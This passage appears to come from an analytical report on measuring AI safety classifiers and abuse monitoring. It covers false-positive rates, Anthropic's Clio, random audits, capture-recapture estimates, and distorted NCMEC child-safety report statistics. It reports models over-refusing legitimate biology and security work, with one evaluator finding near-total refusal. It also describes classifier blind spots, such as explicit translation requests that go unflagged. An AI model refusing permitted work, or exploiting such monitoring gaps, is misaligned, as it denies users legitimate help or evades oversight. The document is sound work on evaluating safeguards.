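The block on the honest tester is a false positive in the sense used so far. Anthropic's biology post, however, defines a false positive as a classifier firing on content outside its intended scope. By that definition, blocking the tester is correct, and so is blocking a virologist working on a vaccine. A company that uses this narrower definition can lower its false-positive rate either by building a better classifier or by declaring more topics to be in scope.

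For the August update, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define what the classifier should block, adding detailed exceptions for harmless uses, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then produced new training data from these rules and retrained the classifier. The 85% reduction therefore reflects both a new decision about what to allow and a better ability to tell requests apart. Anthropic checked that the new version still generally blocks harmful and dual-use research requests, but it published no detection rates for the two versions, so outsiders can't tell whether the new one misses more harm.

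### The same users, a different log

Suppose Fable 5 blocks 10,000 biology requests and 5,000 cyber requests a day before the August update, and the update cuts biology blocks by exactly 85%. The last row adds a 60% cut in cyber blocks, as if the September figure applied to every product.

| | Biology blocks | Cyber blocks | Total | Cyber's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the August update | 10,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 33% |
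| After it | 1,500 | 5,000 | 6,500 | 77% |
| After the September update | 1,500 | 2,000 | 3,500 | 57% |

People ask for exactly the same things in all three rows, but a manager who saw only the last column might conclude that hackers started using the model in August and began to lose interest in September.

A disproportionality screen would produce the same error. If a third of the blocks on the company's other models concern cyber, the PRR for Fable 5 and cyber rises overnight from 1.0 to 2.3, past the usual threshold of 2. With thousands of blocks a day, the pair would also easily pass a significance test.

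In this example the rate gives the right answer, because neither the 5,000 cyber blocks nor the number of requests changed. But the rate would have misled an analyst after the July update. The new classifier flagged more ordinary coding, so cyber blocks per million requests would have risen even if use had stayed the same. Shares work well when a filter becomes stricter in every category at once, but Anthropic adjusted one category at a time.

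A change to the product can raise the count even if the filter stays the same. Because the classifiers check everything the model reads, a company that connects its model to users' email or gives it a longer memory also gives the classifiers more text that might trigger a block. The blocked material stays in the conversation, so a user who switches back to Fable 5 may trigger the same safeguard again. Bricken and colleagues warn developers that resubmitting a refused request only produces another refusal. One toxicology paper in an uploaded folder could therefore cause several biology blocks for someone who never asked about poisons.

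Customers also move between models with different filters. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, biology questions do not trigger fallbacks in Opus 5, while Opus 5.5 has biology classifiers similar to Fable 5's. If a research hospital upgraded its staff from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, it would start seeing biology fallbacks.

Even a correct figure for the share of use affected is easy to misread. At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A session can contain many requests. If each session had 20, all with the same independent chance of being blocked, then blocks in 5% of sessions would mean that about 0.26% of requests were blocked. The figure also includes correct blocks. SecurityBrief quotes a practitioner who took it for a false-positive rate of roughly 5% and then found significantly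 more blocks on legitimate security prompts.

The practitioner's tests are consistent with Anthropic's figure, because people who test security products send far more security prompts than the average user. Outside evaluations of Fable 5 show how much the mix of requests matters. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collected several of them. The model fell back on roughly 8% of the tasks in one general index and about 35% in a test of long projects. Another evaluator reported a refusal rate of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions.

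### How many blocks are correct

Because harmful exchanges are rare, most of the exchanges that even an accurate classifier blocks are harmless, much as most drug alerts turn out to be false. The share of blocked exchanges that are harmful is the *positive predictive value* (PPV). If 10 of one million exchanges are harmful and the classifier catches 90% of them, it blocks nine harmful exchanges.

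| False-positive rate | Harmful exchanges blocked | Harmless exchanges blocked | PPV | Blocks per harmful exchange found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 9 | 3,800 | 0.24% | 423 |
| 0.05% | 9 | 500 | 1.8% | 57 |

The general formula is

PPV = (s × p) ÷ (s × p + f × (1 − p))

where *s* is the share of harmful exchanges that the classifier catches, *p* is the share of all exchanges that are harmful, and *f* is the false-positive rate. When *p* is this small, the PPV is roughly s × p ÷ f. Cutting the false-positive rate therefore helps much more than catching the last harmful exchange. With a rate of 0.05%, raising *s* from 90% to 100% moves the PPV only from 1.8% to 2.0%. For half of the blocks to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to nine in a million.

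The PPV also depends on who uses the product. If 1,000 exchanges in a million were harmful instead of 10, about 64% of the same classifier's blocks would be correct, with the same 0.05% false-positive rate. A block is therefore much stronger evidence of harm in a product that attracts attackers than in a general chatbot.

A low PPV makes the total number of blocks a poor measure of misuse. If the harmful exchanges doubled from 10 to 20, the total would rise from 509 to 518, which is well within chance variation for a count that size. If instead the false-positive rate rose from 0.05% to 0.06%, the total would rise by 100. The count mostly measures how often the classifier blocks harmless exchanges, and it leaves out the harmful ones that the classifier missed.

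### Where 0.38% and 0.05% come from

The two rates in the example match figures published for Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic trains on conversations generated from written rules about what is allowed. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a 0.38% increase in refusals of harmless queries for the first generation and a refusal rate of 0.05% for the second, a drop of 87%. But the two underlying papers measured different things.

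*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that a classifier for chemical weapons increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. That is about 19 conversations, so few that the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.55 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) instead reports the share of all queries that its system flagged in a month of traffic on a different model. That system also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

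Both figures are counts of refusals, made without checking which of the refused exchanges were harmless. They are still reasonable estimates of a false-positive rate if nearly all traffic is harmless. In the example above, the classifier blocks 0.0509% of all exchanges, and its false-positive rate is 0.05%. But the two figures can't be used to estimate the PPV, because treating every refusal as a mistake means assuming that the PPV is zero.

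The size of the improvement depends on the starting point. Cunningham and colleagues also give a refusal rate of 0.073% for their version of the older design on production traffic. From that rate, the drop to 0.05% is about 32% rather than 87%. Two intermediate designs refused even less than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%. The prototype that outside testers attacked in the 2025 study refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, and an improved version refused about 1.74%. The highest of these rates is more than a thousand times the lowest, although the filters share a name and have much the same purpose.

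Developers partly choose these rates in advance, but a threshold set on one body of text does not determine how many blocks it will produce on another. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of the older design and its first replacement so that each would refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On production traffic, the older design's refusal rate was 0.073% and the replacement's was 0.038%.

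Neither 0.38% nor 0.05% applies to Fable 5, whose filters cover a much wider range of content. The assumed detection rate of 90% is also only illustrative. The 2025 classifier blocked 95% of artificial attempts to get around it in a test, but real attackers can keep changing their methods until one works.

### Publicity and the count

Drug-safety researchers call the extra reports that follow publicity about a drug *stimulated reporting*. When the publicity is a warning about one reaction, it can lead to *notoriety bias*, in which the extra reports seem to confirm the warning that caused them.

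The *Weber effect* is named after J. C. P. Weber, who observed in the 1980s that British reports on anti-inflammatory drugs rose until about the end of a drug's second year on the market and then declined. Researchers dispute how general this pattern is, since later analyses of American data found that many newer drugs did not follow it. The evidence on stimulated reporting is also mixed: reports jumped after some warnings but did not visibly change after others. An analyst should therefore check for these effects in each case rather than correct for them automatically.

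News coverage can change what people type, even though it doesn't change the score a classifier gives to a particular request. When Anthropic announced Fable 5's return, it also invited security researchers to look for ways around the cyber safeguards and submit them through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. Those who accepted presumably triggered many cyber blocks in July, when the new classifier was also flagging more harmless code. Headlines about a model's hacking abilities may also lead curious people to try them. Publicity would then raise cyber's share of the log, much as in notoriety bias.

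The number of blocked outputs from a new model might also follow something like the Weber curve, as curious users lose interest after the launch, regular users learn which questions to avoid, and the company narrows its filters. The first two causes are speculative for Fable 5, but the third is documented. Narrower filters alone could make the August log look as though people had stopped asking about biology.

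### Running two classifiers on the same traffic

An AI company can run its old classifier alongside the new one, an option drug regulators lack because they can't ask last year's doctors to judge this year's patients. Cunningham and colleagues tested their system this way from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a *shadow deployment*, where a classifier scores live traffic but its verdicts don't affect users.

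To keep its counts comparable, the company would record both verdicts on every exchange for a few weeks. One day of biology requests in the invented example might look like this:

| | New classifier blocks | New classifier allows |
|---|---|---|
| Old classifier blocks | 1,400 | 8,600 |
| Old classifier allows | 100 | all other exchanges |

The old classifier blocks 10,000 exchanges and the new one blocks 1,500, so the company can multiply older counts by 0.15 to compare them with newer ones. A count of 12,000 biology blocks on a day in July would correspond to about 1,800 under the new classifier. The factor depends on the mix of requests, so calculating one for each product is safer.

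Reviewers can read all 100 exchanges that only the new classifier blocks. The 8,600 that it now allows are more worrying, because any harmful ones will no longer appear in the log. If reviewers read a random 300 of these and find nothing harmful, they can be 95% confident that the harmful share is below about 1%, which could still mean up to 86 harmful exchanges a day. Reading 3,000 and finding nothing harmful would lower that limit to about 9.

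After the switch, the old classifier can still help explain changes in the number of blocks. Suppose that a month later the log shows 2,000 biology blocks a day, up from 1,500. If the old classifier's count has also risen by a third, people are probably asking more biology questions. If the old count hasn't changed, people may have started asking for something that only the new classifier catches, or someone may have adjusted the new classifier without recording it.

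Keeping an old filter running adds to computing costs. Anthropic's first generation of Constitutional Classifiers added 23.7%, and the second adds about 1%. Running the first generation on a random 5% of traffic would add a little over 1%, which seems reasonable.

Anthropic also has to plan such comparisons in advance, because it deletes almost all Fable 5 conversations after 30 days and can rescore only recent ones. By the August update, most launch-week text should have been gone. To compare August with June, Anthropic would have had to keep the June classifier running all summer.

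A staggered release can partly make up for a missing overlap. The August update reached Anthropic's own platform before the other cloud services. If biology blocks fell on Anthropic's platform but stayed level on the others, the classifier probably caused the drop, whereas a fall everywhere would suggest that use had changed. Customers of different services may ask different things, but that matters less when the analyst compares changes rather than levels.

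Running two classifiers in parallel gives a less reliable comparison once the live one interrupts a conversation with a block. The other classifier then cannot check the answer the model would have written or the questions that would have followed. It is therefore best to compare only the first block in each conversation, and to treat input and output checks separately.

A new model causes more difficulty. The second-generation system that Cunningham and colleagues tested relies partly on a probe that reads the internal activity of the model it protects, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Developers have to train a new probe for each model, which makes it in effect a different classifier. On 1 September Anthropic released a new model and new cyber safeguards together. If those safeguards include a probe of this kind, no parallel run could fully separate the effect of the filter from that of the model, and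 it would be better to start a new series of counts on that date than to continue the old one.

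## Anthropic's Clio: estimating what the filters miss

Running an old and a new classifier side by side shows which exchanges only one of them blocks, but it misses harmful exchanges that both allow. To find those, a company has to examine conversations that no safeguard flagged, which is difficult when users send millions of messages a day, many of them private.

Anthropic published a tool for this, Clio (short for "Claude insights and observations"), in December 2024 and renamed it Anthropic Insights in August 2026. Clio has Claude group conversations by subject and describe each group, so that staff can look for problems without reading every conversation.

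### How Clio works

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe the process in *Clio*. It usually starts with a random sample of conversations and has four main steps:

1. Summarise: a model notes several features of each conversation, such as its language, its length and what the user wanted, and leaves out private details.
2. Group: another model turns each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the conversations into clusters, placing each one in the cluster with the nearest centre.
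3. Label: Claude reads some of the summaries in each cluster, writes a title and description, and arranges the clusters from broad subjects to narrow ones.
4. Review: staff explore the clusters on a map, which they can colour by any feature, for instance the share of conversations that a safety classifier flagged.

Tamkin and colleagues estimate that processing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81 at 2024 prices, so a company can afford to do it often.

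For general research, Clio protects privacy by discarding clusters with too few accounts or conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information could leak from the system, gives fewer than 50 chats as an example of "too few". Safety investigations skip this step, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results back to individual accounts.

Clio is somewhat less accurate on the material that matters most for safety. In a test with about 19,500 artificial conversations on ordinary subjects, it put 94% in the right category. The figure was 84% for a similar number of conversations about subjects such as illegal drug manufacturing. Tamkin and colleagues suspect that Claude's evasiveness explains part of the gap, because Claude handled these conversations less well and had also written poorer test conversations.

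### Abuse that no single conversation reveals

In late September 2024, Clio found a large cluster of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. *Clio* (2024), Anthropic's post introducing the tool, describes these accounts as an automated network producing spam. No single conversation broke a rule, since anyone may ask for keywords, but Anthropic forbids coordinated abuse and removed the accounts after investigating them.

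A block log would have been useless here, because no single conversation contained anything for a filter to block. Drug regulators face the same problem, since one heart attack in a 70-year-old patient is not suspicious but a hundred among the users of one new drug would be.

Clio also found accounts that were reselling access to Claude, and a group of accounts that used the same elaborate prompt to start sexually explicit role-play. The individual role-play conversations broke a rule, but Anthropic doesn't usually ban an account for a single violation of that kind. It removed these accounts because they were acting together. Several of the schemes used formats that a search for matching text would have missed, but Clio groups conversations by meaning.

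Staff still have to investigate each cluster, and Anthropic did not ban anyone automatically based on Clio's output. A cluster of similar requests could equally come from a school class doing the same homework.

Anthropic also ran Clio at times when it expected surprises, such as the launch of a feature that let Claude operate a computer and the months before the 2024 US elections. Most of the election-related activity Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its policy already prohibited, so in that case Clio mostly found a familiar kind of misuse.

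### Testing the safety classifiers on a random sample

Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to look for mistakes in Anthropic's safety classifiers. They took a random sample of 500,000 consumer conversations from 31 October to 13 November 2024, including conversations that no classifier had flagged. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave each one a *concern score* from 1 (least likely to be concerning) to 5 (most likely). The researchers then compared each cluster's average concern score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged.

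The correlation between the two measures was 0.71, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. This is fairly good agreement, but the disagreements are more useful. A cluster with a low concern score and many flags probably contains false positives, and one with a high score and few flags may contain harmful conversations that the classifiers missed.

The classifiers wrongly flagged job seekers' requests for help with their own résumés. A résumé is full of personal information, which is also common in attempts to track or target someone. They also flagged harmless programming questions related to security, as well as conversations about *Dungeons & Dragons*, a fantasy game whose players discuss weapons, attacks and damage. If a new edition of the game prompted more of these conversations, an analyst who knew only the number of flags might think violent intent had risen.

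The classifiers often failed to flag requests to translate sexually explicit content, even though these requests break Anthropic's rules. They flagged 60% of conversations in a cluster about writing an "uncensored novel" with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a cluster about unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes.

The unflagged shares, 40% and 69%, don't measure how much harm the classifiers missed in these two clusters. Some of these conversations may have been acceptable, since a story can have a sensitive theme without breaking any rule. Even when the classifiers missed a violation, the user may not have obtained anything harmful because, as Tamkin and colleagues point out, Claude may have refused or another safeguard may have prevented the harm.

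The averages can also hide mistakes. If half the conversations in a cluster are harmful and the classifiers flag only the harmless half, the flag rate will match the average concern even though every decision was wrong. The correlation of 0.71 is therefore stronger evidence that the classifiers respond to the right subjects than that they pick out the right conversations.

### One model as the judge of another

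The test's most serious weakness is that Tamkin and colleagues treated the concern score as the truth. The score is Claude's judgment, which may be wrong in the same cases as the classifiers. If both miss a new type of fraud, its cluster gets a low score and few flags, and the map doesn't distinguish it from a cluster about recipes.

AI judges tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models judged the same 1,000 items, and all nine were wrong on 51 of them. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item on average. Together, the nine models provided about as much information as two independent judges.

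Anthropic's staff checked the concern scores by hand on 200 conversations, and their ratings agreed closely with Claude's (a rank correlation of 0.84). Half of the conversations were chosen at random, and the classifiers had flagged the other half. This is a reasonable test of whether Claude can tell flagged conversations from ordinary ones, but it barely tests whether Claude recognises harm that the classifiers missed. If one unflagged conversation in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample of 100 has about a 90% chance of containing none.

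Clio is also poorly suited to finding a single extreme case. K-means puts every conversation into a cluster, so one request for help with a chemical weapon might end up among a thousand questions about chemistry homework. If the request scores 5 and the homework questions score 1, the cluster's average rises to only about 1.004, and its title will presumably still be about homework. Skipping the minimum cluster size in safety investigations doesn't solve this. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for such cases and cannot prove that a behaviour is absent.

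### How many side effects go unreported

Drug regulators have long known that most side effects never reach their databases. Hazell and Shakir (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*. In each study, researchers had searched intensively for side effects in a group of patients, and Hazell and Shakir calculated what percentage of these had gone unreported. The median was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%.

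If 82% of cases go unreported, 100 reports represent about 560 cases, but if 98% do, they represent 5,000. So a regulator can't multiply its reports by a standard number to learn how many patients a drug has harmed.

Doctors often fail to report even serious reactions. In five studies from general practice, they failed to report 80% of serious reactions, compared with 95% of all reactions. In five hospital studies, 95% of the more serious reactions went unreported. Toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which the skin detaches, is life-threatening and very hard to overlook, yet only 4% of 674 episodes in Canada over six years reached the national monitoring programme, according to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*.

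A French study found a similar pattern for kidney injuries. *Use of the Capture-Recapture Method to Estimate the Frequency* (Rey, Gras and colleagues, 2022) compared the reports from one university hospital with the hospital's patient records for the same six months. Doctors were more likely to report severe injuries, but they reported only 19 of the 93 known cases in the most severe grade, and 2 of the 36 in which the patient died.

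García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues reviewed 65 studies of the reasons in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (2023). The most common were ignorance of what to report and how (in 86% of the studies) and lethargy, which includes lack of time (85%). Severity doesn't remove these obstacles, since a doctor with a critically ill patient is probably busier than usual. Another reason, in 46% of the studies, was a belief that only safe drugs reach the market and that their serious reactions are already well documented. That belief would discourage doctors from reporting the cases regulators most need. Some doctors also feared looking foolish if they reported a mere suspicion.

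A safety classifier misses cases for different reasons than doctors do, but its misses may distort the record more. If doctors reported 6% of every reaction to every drug, the proportional reporting ratio would stay about the same. A classifier that catches most explicit stories but hardly any explicit translations changes that ratio. The block log would then show a problem with fiction and none with translation, no matter how many people were using the model to translate forbidden material.

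### Why reviewing only flagged conversations is misleading

Each study in Hazell and Shakir's review had to find side effects without relying on reports. An AI company similarly needs to examine conversations that its classifiers didn't flag. It may be tempted to skip this because reviewers will find almost no harm in random conversations but plenty in flagged ones.

Reviewers who read only flagged conversations can't learn what the classifier misses. They know only about the harmful conversations it caught, so it seems to catch everything. Medical researchers call this *verification bias*. For example, it occurs when doctors biopsy only patients whose scans looked suspicious, then use the biopsy results to judge the scan.

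The bias can also make a worsening situation look like an improvement. If people who write forbidden stories discover that translation requests get past the filter and switch to them, the number of harmful conversations among the flagged ones will fall, and reviewers might credit the filter. If the company then trains the next classifier on the reviewed conversations, it will get better at judging stories but not translations.

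### An estimate from a random audit

The remedy is a *random audit*, in which reviewers read a random sample that includes unflagged traffic. Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 of one million conversations. Reviewers read all 1,000 and find that 400 (40%) are harmful. They also read a random 10,000 of the 999,000 unflagged conversations and find five harmful ones.

Five in 10,000 is 0.05%, and 0.05% of 999,000 is about 500. The full picture is then roughly as follows:

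| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | about 500 | about 998,500 | 999,000 |

There are about 900 harmful conversations in all, and the classifier caught 400 of them:

share caught = 400 ÷ (400 + 500) ≈ 44%

Without the audit, the company would have known about the 600 false positives and none of the 500 misses.

The estimate is rough because the reviewers found only five harmful conversations. With a different sample, they might easily have found two or nine. A 95% interval for the number of misses runs from about 160 to 1,170, so the classifier could be catching between 26% and 71% of the harm. The precision depends mainly on how many harmful conversations the audit finds. If reviewers read 100,000 conversations and found 50 harmful ones, the range would narrow to about 38% to 52%.

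That is too much reading for most human teams, but an AI system could do it. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues describe such an audit at Pinterest, the image-sharing site, in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026). For more than a year, Pinterest has drawn a random sample every day, typically 10,000 to 100,000 items for each policy area, and had a language model label it. The company can usually detect a week-to-week change of 5% to 6.5%. The audit's results correlate only weakly with the number of confirmed user reports, which suggests reports would have been a poor substitute.

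When harm is rare, even a very accurate AI reviewer can greatly inflate the estimate of missed harm. Suppose it recognises 90% of harmful conversations and wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless ones. Among 10,000 unflagged conversations, five of them harmful, it would mark about 4.5 harmful and 10 harmless ones. A company that trusted these labels would estimate 1,450 misses instead of 500, and conclude that its classifier catches only 22% of the harm.

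Statisticians can correct for this with the *Rogan–Gladen formula*, which Dobi and colleagues use when errors become too large to ignore:

true share = (measured share − f) ÷ (r − f)

Here *r* is the share of harmful items that the labeller recognises and *f* is its false-positive rate. In the example, the formula turns 0.145% back into 0.05%. But it works only if the company knows *f* very accurately. If the true false-positive rate were 0.14% and the company believed it was 0.1%, the corrected estimate would be nearly twice the real share. It seems safer to have a person read every conversation that the AI reviewer marks. The reviewer marks only about 15 in 10,000, so this takes little time, and the only errors left are the few harmful conversations that it failed to mark.

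Pinterest also makes its audit more efficient by sampling risky items more often. Each item's chance of selection depends on how many people saw it and on a risk score from the site's existing filters. To avoid biasing the estimate, an item with ten times the usual chance counts for a tenth as much. In three policy areas, the sample contained 6 to 11 times as many violations for the same amount of labelling. Every item has some chance of selection, and Pinterest never uses the filters' scores as labels, because otherwise the audit would repeat the filters' mistakes.

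For a safety classifier, this works well for near misses. Suppose that 50,000 of the unflagged conversations scored just below the threshold. Reviewers read 5,000 of these and find 40 harmful ones, which implies about 400 misses, with a range of 290 to 545. They also read 5,000 of the 949,000 conversations that scored lower and find no harmful ones. There could still be up to about 570 harmful conversations in this lower-scoring group, and a new kind of misuse is most likely to be there.

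A random audit also misses some harm. If only ten unflagged conversations in the million concerned biological weapons, a sample of 10,000 would contain none of them about 90% of the time. An auditor who read one conversation from the spam network would rightly mark it as harmless, because the abuse became visible only when Clio grouped the conversations. A company therefore needs both methods, but it can't rely on either to find the rarest and most dangerous requests.

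### An estimate from two detectors

Another approach compares the results of two separate detectors. Suppose both check the same conversations, and reviewers confirm which flagged conversations are harmful. The first detector catches 300 harmful conversations and the second catches 200, including 60 that both catch.

The second detector caught 60 of the 300 that the first one found, which is 20%. If it catches 20% of all harmful conversations, then its 200 must be a fifth of the total:

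total = 300 × 200 ÷ 60 = 1,000

The two detectors together found 440 different conversations, so about 560 escaped both. Chance alone makes this estimate uncertain. A slightly adjusted formula, used, for example, in *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands*, gives a total of 991 conversations, with a 95% interval from about 810 to 1,175.

The method is called *capture-recapture* because ecologists developed it to count animals. They caught some, marked and released them, and then counted how many marked ones were in a second catch. Rey and colleagues used it for the kidney injuries. The hospital's records contained 445 cases caused by drugs and the reporting database contained 36, with 27 in both. This suggests about 593 cases in all, of which doctors had reported 6%.

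The calculation requires the two lists to be independent, meaning that a conversation on the first list is no more likely than any other harmful conversation to be on the second. Two filters trained on the same written policy will almost certainly violate this condition. Both learned from similar examples, so both catch blunt requests and miss disguised ones. This makes the overlap larger than it would be by chance, so the estimated total is too low.

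For example, suppose there are 2,000 harmful conversations: 1,000 blunt requests and 1,000 translations. The first detector catches 30% of the blunt requests, the second independently catches 20% of them, and neither catches any translations. They find 300 and 200 conversations, with 60 in common. These are the same numbers as above, so they again give an estimate of 1,000, half the true total. Collecting more data from these two detectors would not reveal the mistake.

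Dependence of this kind made the method fail almost completely in a recent experiment on the logs of AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools). In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) replayed recorded sessions in runs of 316 to 353 actions and shut down parts of the logging system so that some records were lost. Two of the logs tended to lose the same records. Estimates from these two logs were too low by 54 actions on average, and their 95% intervals contained the true number in only 10 of 277 runs.

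The method worked much better when Theodoro compared those logs with a different kind of evidence, the changes the agents had left in the system they worked on. The intervals then contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs, or 269 of 300 if we count as failures the 23 runs that Theodoro excluded for technical reasons. This suggests that an AI company should pair its classifier with a source that fails for different reasons, such as complaints from people who received fraudulent messages, rather than with a second classifier, which would be more convenient but much less informative.

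Even sources that appear separate can be linked. According to *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, the hospital doctors who code a patient's diagnosis are often also responsible for notifying other disease registers, so a case in one source is more likely to be in the other. The review recommends using at least three sources, which lets researchers check for some of this dependence.

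Other mistakes make the estimate too high. A block by one detector can keep the other from seeing the rest of the conversation, which makes the overlap between their detections too small. The same problem occurs when two classifiers run in parallel.

False positives also inflate the estimate if nobody removes them. Suppose half of the second detector's 200 conversations were harmless and the 60 shared ones were all harmful. The correct calculation is then 300 × 100 ÷ 60, or 500, so the false positives doubled the estimate. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) shows that when one list is complete, the estimate is too high by a factor of one divided by the share of correct entries in the other.

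If reviewers have confirmed the harm and both detectors saw the same material, the remaining error probably makes the estimate too low, so the company can treat 1,000 as a rough minimum. A random audit gives a more reliable estimate because the filters' blind spots don't affect which conversations the reviewers read.

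## Child-safety reports in 2025: how one company's reports hid the rest

The logs and detectors discussed so far belonged to a single company. When many companies send automated reports to a shared database, one company's reports can distort what the others' reports appear to show. This happened in 2025 at the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a private American nonprofit whose CyberTipline collects reports of suspected child sexual exploitation and makes them available to the police. US online companies must report such cases when they learn of them. But the law doesn't require them to search for cases or to send substantive information, NCMEC vice president Staca Shehan told a Senate subcommittee (*Testimony of Staca Shehan*, 2026).

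The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025. According to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026), more than 1.5 million of these were connected to generative AI. One account, Amazon AI Services, sent 1.1 million of them, and none of those contained anything the police could act on.

Amazon found the material it reported while checking web data before using it to train its models. The reports involved no user requests or model responses, so they were not records of blocked outputs.

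### What Amazon had found

Amazon scanned billions of publicly available items for known child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and removed anything suspicious. It used *hashing*, in which software computes a digital fingerprint of each file and compares it with the fingerprints of known abuse images. Some versions also accept near matches, to catch images that have been cropped or compressed, but looser matching flags more unrelated files. An Amazon spokesperson said the company had deliberately used an "over-inclusive threshold" and expected many false positives (*Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*, The Star, 2026, a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation).

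Amazon (2026) gave the number of false positives in an April letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Amazon had reported 1,098,047 items, and its reviewers confirmed that 4,376 of them were CSAM. Amazon retracted its reports of the other 1,093,671 items (99.60%), which were not CSAM.

That is about 250 false reports for every correct one, but the scan may still have been quite accurate. Amazon doesn't say how many billions of items it scanned. If it was two billion, the scan wrongly matched about 0.055% of the harmless ones, close to the 0.05% refusal rate of Anthropic's second-generation classifiers. Here too, real cases were so rare that even a small error rate produced far more false reports than correct ones.

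A loose threshold makes sense for cleaning training data, because a company with billions of images loses almost nothing by discarding a million harmless ones. It is a poor choice for reports that another organisation's staff have to handle. An AI company could make the same mistake by sending every block in its log to investigators, since a threshold that is right for blocking may be far too low for raising an alert.

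NCMEC and Amazon give different accounts of why the reports were so poor. Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, told Bloomberg that NCMEC had been "really clear" with Amazon that it could do nothing with the reports. In Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, Amazon said it had warned NCMEC in 2024 that the reports would lack the necessary detail because the data came from third parties. Amazon also said it had set up a separate channel so that these reports wouldn't dilute its other reports.

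Both accounts could be true, because Amazon could have warned NCMEC that its reports would lack detail without saying that nearly all of them would be wrong. NCMEC says it learned about the false positives only in January 2026. Amazon's explanation that it didn't have the data is less convincing, since it later found web addresses for at least some of the confirmed material. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026), NCMEC also told Grassley that an Amazon representative had said the systems were intentionally designed not to keep information about the content or the user. Amazon helps fund NCMEC and has a seat on its board, so it is surprising that the two didn't clear this up sooner.

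Amazon now has people check each detection from the public web before reporting it, and it includes the file and its source address in the report, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026).

### One checkbox for very different events

The CyberTipline form has a single checkbox labelled "Generative AI". According to the technical documentation, it marks a file believed to be AI-generated. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* points out that companies also tick it for known abuse images found in training data or uploaded by a user with a prompt, and for written requests for abuse images. A drug database with the same flaw might use one code for a heart attack, a normal heart scan and a question about heart medicine.

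This ambiguity misled the public for half a year. In July 2025 the *New York Times* reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024. The article described a flood of AI-generated abuse images, although 380,000 of the reports came from Amazon. The next day the newspaper added a correction, quoted in Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*, stating that the figure also included attempts to create such images, but this still did not describe what Amazon had reported. A press release for a Senate bill then cited the article as evidence that AI-generated material was spreading at an alarming rate.

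In January 2026, Bloomberg revealed that none of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated material. At first, the best available explanation was that the reports were matches to known images of real victims. Amazon's review later showed that 99.6% of its 2025 reports were not of CSAM.

Pfefferkorn concluded in January that there had never been a massive increase in AI-generated CSAM and that the number of such reports was very low. This is right about the Amazon reports, but the figures NCMEC published in March make the rest look less reassuring. Excluding Amazon, there were about 105,000 AI-related reports in the first half of 2025 and about 400,000 in the whole year, which leaves about 295,000 for the second half. The other companies' reports had nearly tripled between the two halves, but Amazon's numbers made this very hard to see.

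The increase does not necessarily mean that misuse tripled. The annual total includes files that NCMEC's own staff identified as AI-generated, and the half-year total may not include them. Elon Musk's AI company xAI also resubmitted all its past reports with better information about the users, and some of these may be counted twice.

### What the other reports were about

NCMEC divided the roughly 400,000 reports that did not come from Amazon into six categories. The shares below are percentages of that total.

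| Category | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| CSAM found in training data | 12,000 | 3% |
| Generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | 7,000 | 2% |
| Attempts to generate CSAM with an uploaded image and a text prompt | 30,000 | 7.5% |
| Using AI tools to alter existing CSAM, without a text prompt | 145,000 | 36% |
| Other uses, such as grooming through chat | 3,000 | 1% |
| Connection with AI unclear | 133,000 | 33% |
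| In none of the published categories | about 70,000 | 17.5% |

NCMEC didn't publish the last row. Its published categories add up to only about 330,000, and it doesn't explain the difference. Rounding is too small to explain it, because NCMEC seems to have rounded each category down only to the nearest thousand or so.

The 30,000 attempts are the closest thing in these data to a block log, because a company that notices an attempt has often stopped it. They make up 2% of all AI-related reports but 7.5% of those that did not come from Amazon. The 7.5% is a minimum, and the share would be 58% if every unclear or missing report were also an attempt.

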